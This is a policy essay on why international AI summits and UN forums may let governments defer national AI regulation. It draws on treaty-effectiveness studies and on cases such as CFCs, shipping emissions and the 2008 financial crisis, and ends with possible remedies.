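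Hosts of the AI summits weakened the declarations mainly because they wanted signatures. The need for consensus doesn't explain it, because a government that dislikes a declaration can leave it unsigned and the others can go ahead. Consensus is more likely to be a problem for the UN Dialogue in 2027, when governments must agree on common understandings. Wilkinson and colleagues note that critics have already accused the Global Digital Compact, and the 2024 UN summit that adopted it, of settling for the lowest common denominator.

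### A threat that other governments believe

A government with a large market can make others worse off if they wait. Opponents of a joint rule may accept it if they expect something worse without it, as American CFC producers did in 1986. But they have to believe the threat, and retaliation can give them reason not to. A government with a large market can also threaten governments that support rules, as the United States did over shipping.

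For frontier AI, the EU is the obvious candidate for other governments to defer to. Wilkinson and colleagues think the "Brussels Effect", in which others adopt EU standards, has yet to appear in AI. The EU has few frontier developers and makes few chips, so critics say it is regulating an industry in which it has little at stake. Many governments that might have copied its law have moved away from strict rules or towards deals with the United States or China.

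This may be a little too pessimistic. South Korea passed its own law, though that doesn't prove the EU influenced it, and most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice. The EU can affect what companies do without persuading any other government. But it has not threatened anything that would get the US government to negotiate.

The United States could make the most credible threat, but it doesn't want a joint rule. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that it can regulate its companies at home whenever it chooses, so it has little reason to negotiate over them internationally. This also makes it hard to blame a forum for US inaction.

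### Who makes the product, and what could replace it

When only a few countries make a product, governments have fewer partners to persuade and fewer factories to watch, which helped with CFCs. But each producer also has more power to refuse, and several of the countries that lead in autonomous weapons have resisted binding rules.

Most of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China. Their governments could therefore settle many of the issues between themselves, but both want to stay ahead. Wilkinson and colleagues note that less capable AI is spreading around the world. If dangerous capabilities spread in the same way, an agreement may later need many more governments than these two.

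Affordable substitutes weaken the case for delay because companies can obey a rule and still make money. DuPont, for example, could sell replacements for CFCs. Shipowners can buy cleaner fuel, but it costs more. An army whose drones face jamming may see no good substitute for autonomy.

Whether AI developers have a substitute for what a rule restricts depends on the rule. A developer can often block help with biological weapons and still sell the rest of the model, and several have added such safeguards without a new law. A limit on general capability is much harder for developers to accept, because it would restrict what customers pay for. Governments can also change which substitutes companies consider affordable, as they did when the prospect of limits on CFCs revived DuPont's interest in alternatives.

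### Companies and voters that want rules

Companies often come to favour joint rules once they face regulation themselves. German shipowners want an IMO measure because their competitors have lighter obligations. AI companies subject to European or Californian law have the same motive, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for industry-wide audits.

Other companies may prefer to weaken the rules that already apply to them. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a campaign group's estimate that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. That figure covers far more than frontier AI and doesn't show what the lobbyists asked for, so it is only a sign of how much influence companies are seeking.

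Deferral is politically riskier when voters want rules. But the worked example about blame suggested that a forum is most likely to replace action when public pressure is moderate.

Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that AI was still a peripheral concern for decision-makers, and expected this to change within two years. By November, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada were promising or demanding some kind of international guardrails. If public pressure has also risen from low to moderate, forums could now displace more national action than they did in their first three years.

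### Does it take a disaster?

A visible disaster can change all these calculations at once. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when inaction costs too much to ignore. In a crisis, leaders have less time, opponents find it harder to block a decision, and coordination looks like a solution. Whether rules follow depends on four things:

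- Leaders present the event as a shared danger.
- Someone has accepted authority to act.
- Procedures for turning decisions into action already exist.
- Enough powerful groups still want the reforms after the emergency has passed.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 destroyed more than $2 trillion in assets. Governments responded by creating the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, and agreeing on stricter capital rules for banks, known as Basel III. The harm hit all the large economies together, and regulators understood how it spread.

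The other two cases offer less support. In 2017 the WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. The United Kingdom reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little international governance followed, because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts and probably several times as many. Governments mostly responded separately, even though the World Health Organization already had an emergency committee and the power to declare an international emergency, so having an institution in place was not enough to produce a joint response. The organisation's members adopted a pandemic agreement only in 2025.

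The severity of a crisis predicts little about how governments respond. Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three cases to show different kinds of response, and they looked only at crises, so their study can't show how often governments make rules without one. Governments banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely. The EU, South Korea and California all passed binding AI laws without waiting for a catastrophe, so at least some substantive AI governance is possible without a crisis.

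Deferral is more plausible for binding international rules, which frontier AI still lacks. Even after a disaster, governments may adopt the easier rules first. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, they adopted treaties on reporting accidents and helping each other within five months, but did not adopt one on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.

An AI disaster might also divide governments. Wilkinson and colleagues think broad rules are most likely after an economic or infrastructure failure that hurts every major power equally. If an American model helped someone attack Chinese hospitals, or a Chinese model helped someone attack American ones, each side might suspect the other. Experts might still cooperate quickly on a narrow technical problem, as they did during WannaCry.

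Governments that believe only a crisis can bring rules may use that belief as an excuse to wait. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments prepare before a crisis by drafting treaty texts, including agreed "red lines", giving their AI institutes formal roles in an emergency, and developing ways to shut models down.

Agreeing on red lines would be difficult for governments that dropped their plan for risk thresholds. But drafting a text is easier than adopting one, and governments can do some of the preparation without foreign partners. A parliament could decide today what kind of incident would allow ministers to order a company to withdraw a model.

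### Checking who complies

A government that can't tell whether its rivals are obeying a rule takes a risk by obeying it. Inspectors could count CFC factories and customs officers could stop shipments, although some illegal trade continues. Autonomous weapons are much harder to inspect, because a software update can change whether a person or the weapon chooses the target.

AI has a similar difficulty. Companies hold most of the test results, and China won't accept checks that give outsiders access to its model weights. Regulators also have little money compared with the industry. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and the United Kingdom gave its institute £100 million for its first two years. They report that most regulators lack the computing power to test frontier models themselves and must rely on what developers tell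 them.

Some AI rules are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Governments can more easily verify how much computing power a rival has than how the rival uses it.

### What studies of many treaties and organisations measure

Studies of many treaties can test whether checking is enough. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 quantitative studies of treaties with more than two members and pooled results from the 82 of higher quality. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The results were converted to a common scale that reflects how clearly an effect stands out from chance, which doesn't directly measure how much good a treaty did.

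For treaties outside trade and finance, Hoffman and colleagues compared four features: transparency, oversight, complaint procedures, and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude in a summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that new treaties in these areas are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

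The evidence for this is thinner than it sounds. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the number of treaties with enforcement:

| Subject | Treaties evaluated | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

The comparison left out trade and finance, so the finding appears to rest on two environmental treaties out of 33. Those two may have worked because of enforcement or something else they had in common. Rejecting a treaty on frontier AI on that basis would be risky.

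Poirier and Hoffman report larger effects when researchers measured from a treaty's signing than from the later legal stages. They suggest that negotiating and signing may themselves influence governments, which would support the view that forums are useful first steps. But a government may also sign when it has already decided to change.

The results on torture fit the idea of cover better. One study found that governments were less likely to torture a year after signing the UN convention against it, and another found they were more likely to. According to Down To Earth, the researchers think authoritarian governments may sign such treaties for immediate political advantage.

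These studies don't measure displacement. They compare outcomes with and without a treaty, so they leave out forums that never produced one. They could even count displacement as success. If governments held back national rules during ten years of negotiation and adopted them once there was a treaty, a before-and-after comparison would make the whole improvement look like the treaty's effect.

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tracked 70 organisations that aimed to free up trade among their members, from 1948 to 2013, to measure whether they still functioned. She counted an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded at least as much as a standard model predicted from their economies' size, the distance between them and ties such as a shared language. It was a "zombie" if it still met but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if the main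 yearbook of international organisations omitted it or listed it as inactive.

About 52 per cent of the organisations were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead. Zombies were nearly four times as common as dead organisations. This fits the examples of the forest forum and the Commission on Sustainable Development better than it fits the hope that governments will close a body that achieves nothing.

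Gray attributes much of the difference to staff. Organisations do better when their secretariats can attract good people and are free to make policy. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Georgetown when Guyana was relatively prosperous, then struggled to recruit as the city became poorer and more violent. The AI summits have no permanent secretariat, so if she is right, they lack what keeps an organisation working between meetings.

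Gray also doubts that states create organisations they expect to fail, because they would be unlikely to rent a building and hire staff for one, especially several times over. This is a fair challenge to Dimitrov's theory, although Gray supports it only with anecdotes. It applies less to a forum that costs little. A government can host one AI summit without paying for the next, and the UN Dialogue meets for two days a year.

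Her categories also don't show whether an organization displaced other action. A zombie organization may have stalled because its members never wanted free trade, in which case it displaced nothing. Counting meetings alone wouldn't help either, because the AI summits would look healthy by that measure.

In *Participation and cooperation in global climate governance*, political scientist Sam Rowan (2019) counted more than 60 climate bodies that states had created outside the UN process. He argues that states which found the UN too slow joined bodies that built capacity and supported ambitious policies, while states that feared expensive obligations joined bodies centred on negotiation and used them to undermine cooperation.

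Rowan (2021) analyzed 63 bodies in *Does Institutional Proliferation Undermine Cooperation?* and found that governments belonging to bodies designed to help with implementation set more ambitious targets under the Paris Agreement. Membership in general was unrelated to targets. Attending many forums is therefore not a sign of either commitment or evasion, and it makes sense to ask what kind of forum a government has joined.

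Rowan comes closest to testing motives, but doesn't show that joining international bodies displaces national action. Governments that are already ambitious may choose implementation bodies, rather than become ambitious by joining them. Rowan would also need to know what targets the reluctant states would have set without their preferred forums. In AI, the network of testing institutes most resembles an implementation body, and its members include South Korea, which has a binding law, and the United Kingdom, which doesn't.

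### Remedies and the trouble with each

A review deadline has more force if something happens automatically when governments miss it. An AI forum could set a date for agreeing on common testing rules, and if governments missed it, a group of governments with large markets would apply their own.

A default rule that large markets would impose in the absence of a joint one discourages stalling only if governments expect it to be imposed. Suppose a government that opposes rules would lose 6 units from a joint rule and 9 if large markets imposed their own. If there is a 50 per cent chance that they will, its expected loss from stalling is 4.5, so it stalls. It prefers the joint rule only if the chance is above two thirds. The EU extended the suspension of its airline charge three times, and each extension gave other governments more reason to expect another. Opponents inside a forum are also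 unlikely to approve a default that hurts them, so the large markets would probably have to set it themselves.

Repeated reviews may make deferral less likely, even without a penalty. *From Gridlock to Ratchet* (Rowan, 2025) found that countries strengthened their climate targets when their closest political partners had made strong pledges in the previous round. Friendly governments often share the same politics, so some might have strengthened their targets anyway. Repeated reviews also require a first round of real pledges, which governments have not made on frontier AI.

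**Smaller groups.** Poirier and Hoffman report suggestive but inconclusive evidence that treaties have less effect when more countries negotiate them, possibly because negotiators weaken the text to satisfy everyone. However, smaller economic organisations negotiated many of the trade treaties that worked, so a treaty's subject may matter more than the number of countries negotiating it. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* describes a proposal by Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater for coalitions of willing countries to move faster where consensus blocks progress.

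Small groups leave out people the rules affect. After the financial crisis, developing countries had little say in the new banking rules, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. A group of willing countries may also leave out the governments that matter most, which for frontier AI are the United States and China. Such a group could still do useful work alongside a larger forum. An article on E-International Relations gives the example of the Australia Group, through which national experts cooperate to support the treaties on chemical and biological weapons.

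Kim and Bridgewater would merge or retire "zombie" treaties that no longer work, and they want an independent body to recommend reforms that governments would have to "consider or comply" with. A government could meet that duty by considering a recommendation and doing nothing. Closing a forum may achieve little if governments replace it with another, as they did with the Commission on Sustainable Development. Governments may also close a forum too early. The ozone talks looked unpromising in early 1986 but produced the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

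A government could regulate now and write into its law that the national rule will end once an international rule takes effect. This addresses the reasonable worry that companies will face two sets of rules, and it removes much of the reason to wait. It also gives foreign companies that dislike the national rule a reason to support an international one.

A weak joint rule could replace a stronger national one. Shipowners already want IMO measures to replace Europe's carbon price. The law could require the joint rule to be at least as strict, but someone would have to judge whether it was. If ministers decide, companies and foreign governments will press them to accept something weaker. If a court or an independent regulator decides, ministers have less room to trade the national rule away, and other governments may doubt that an agreement with those ministers will end it.
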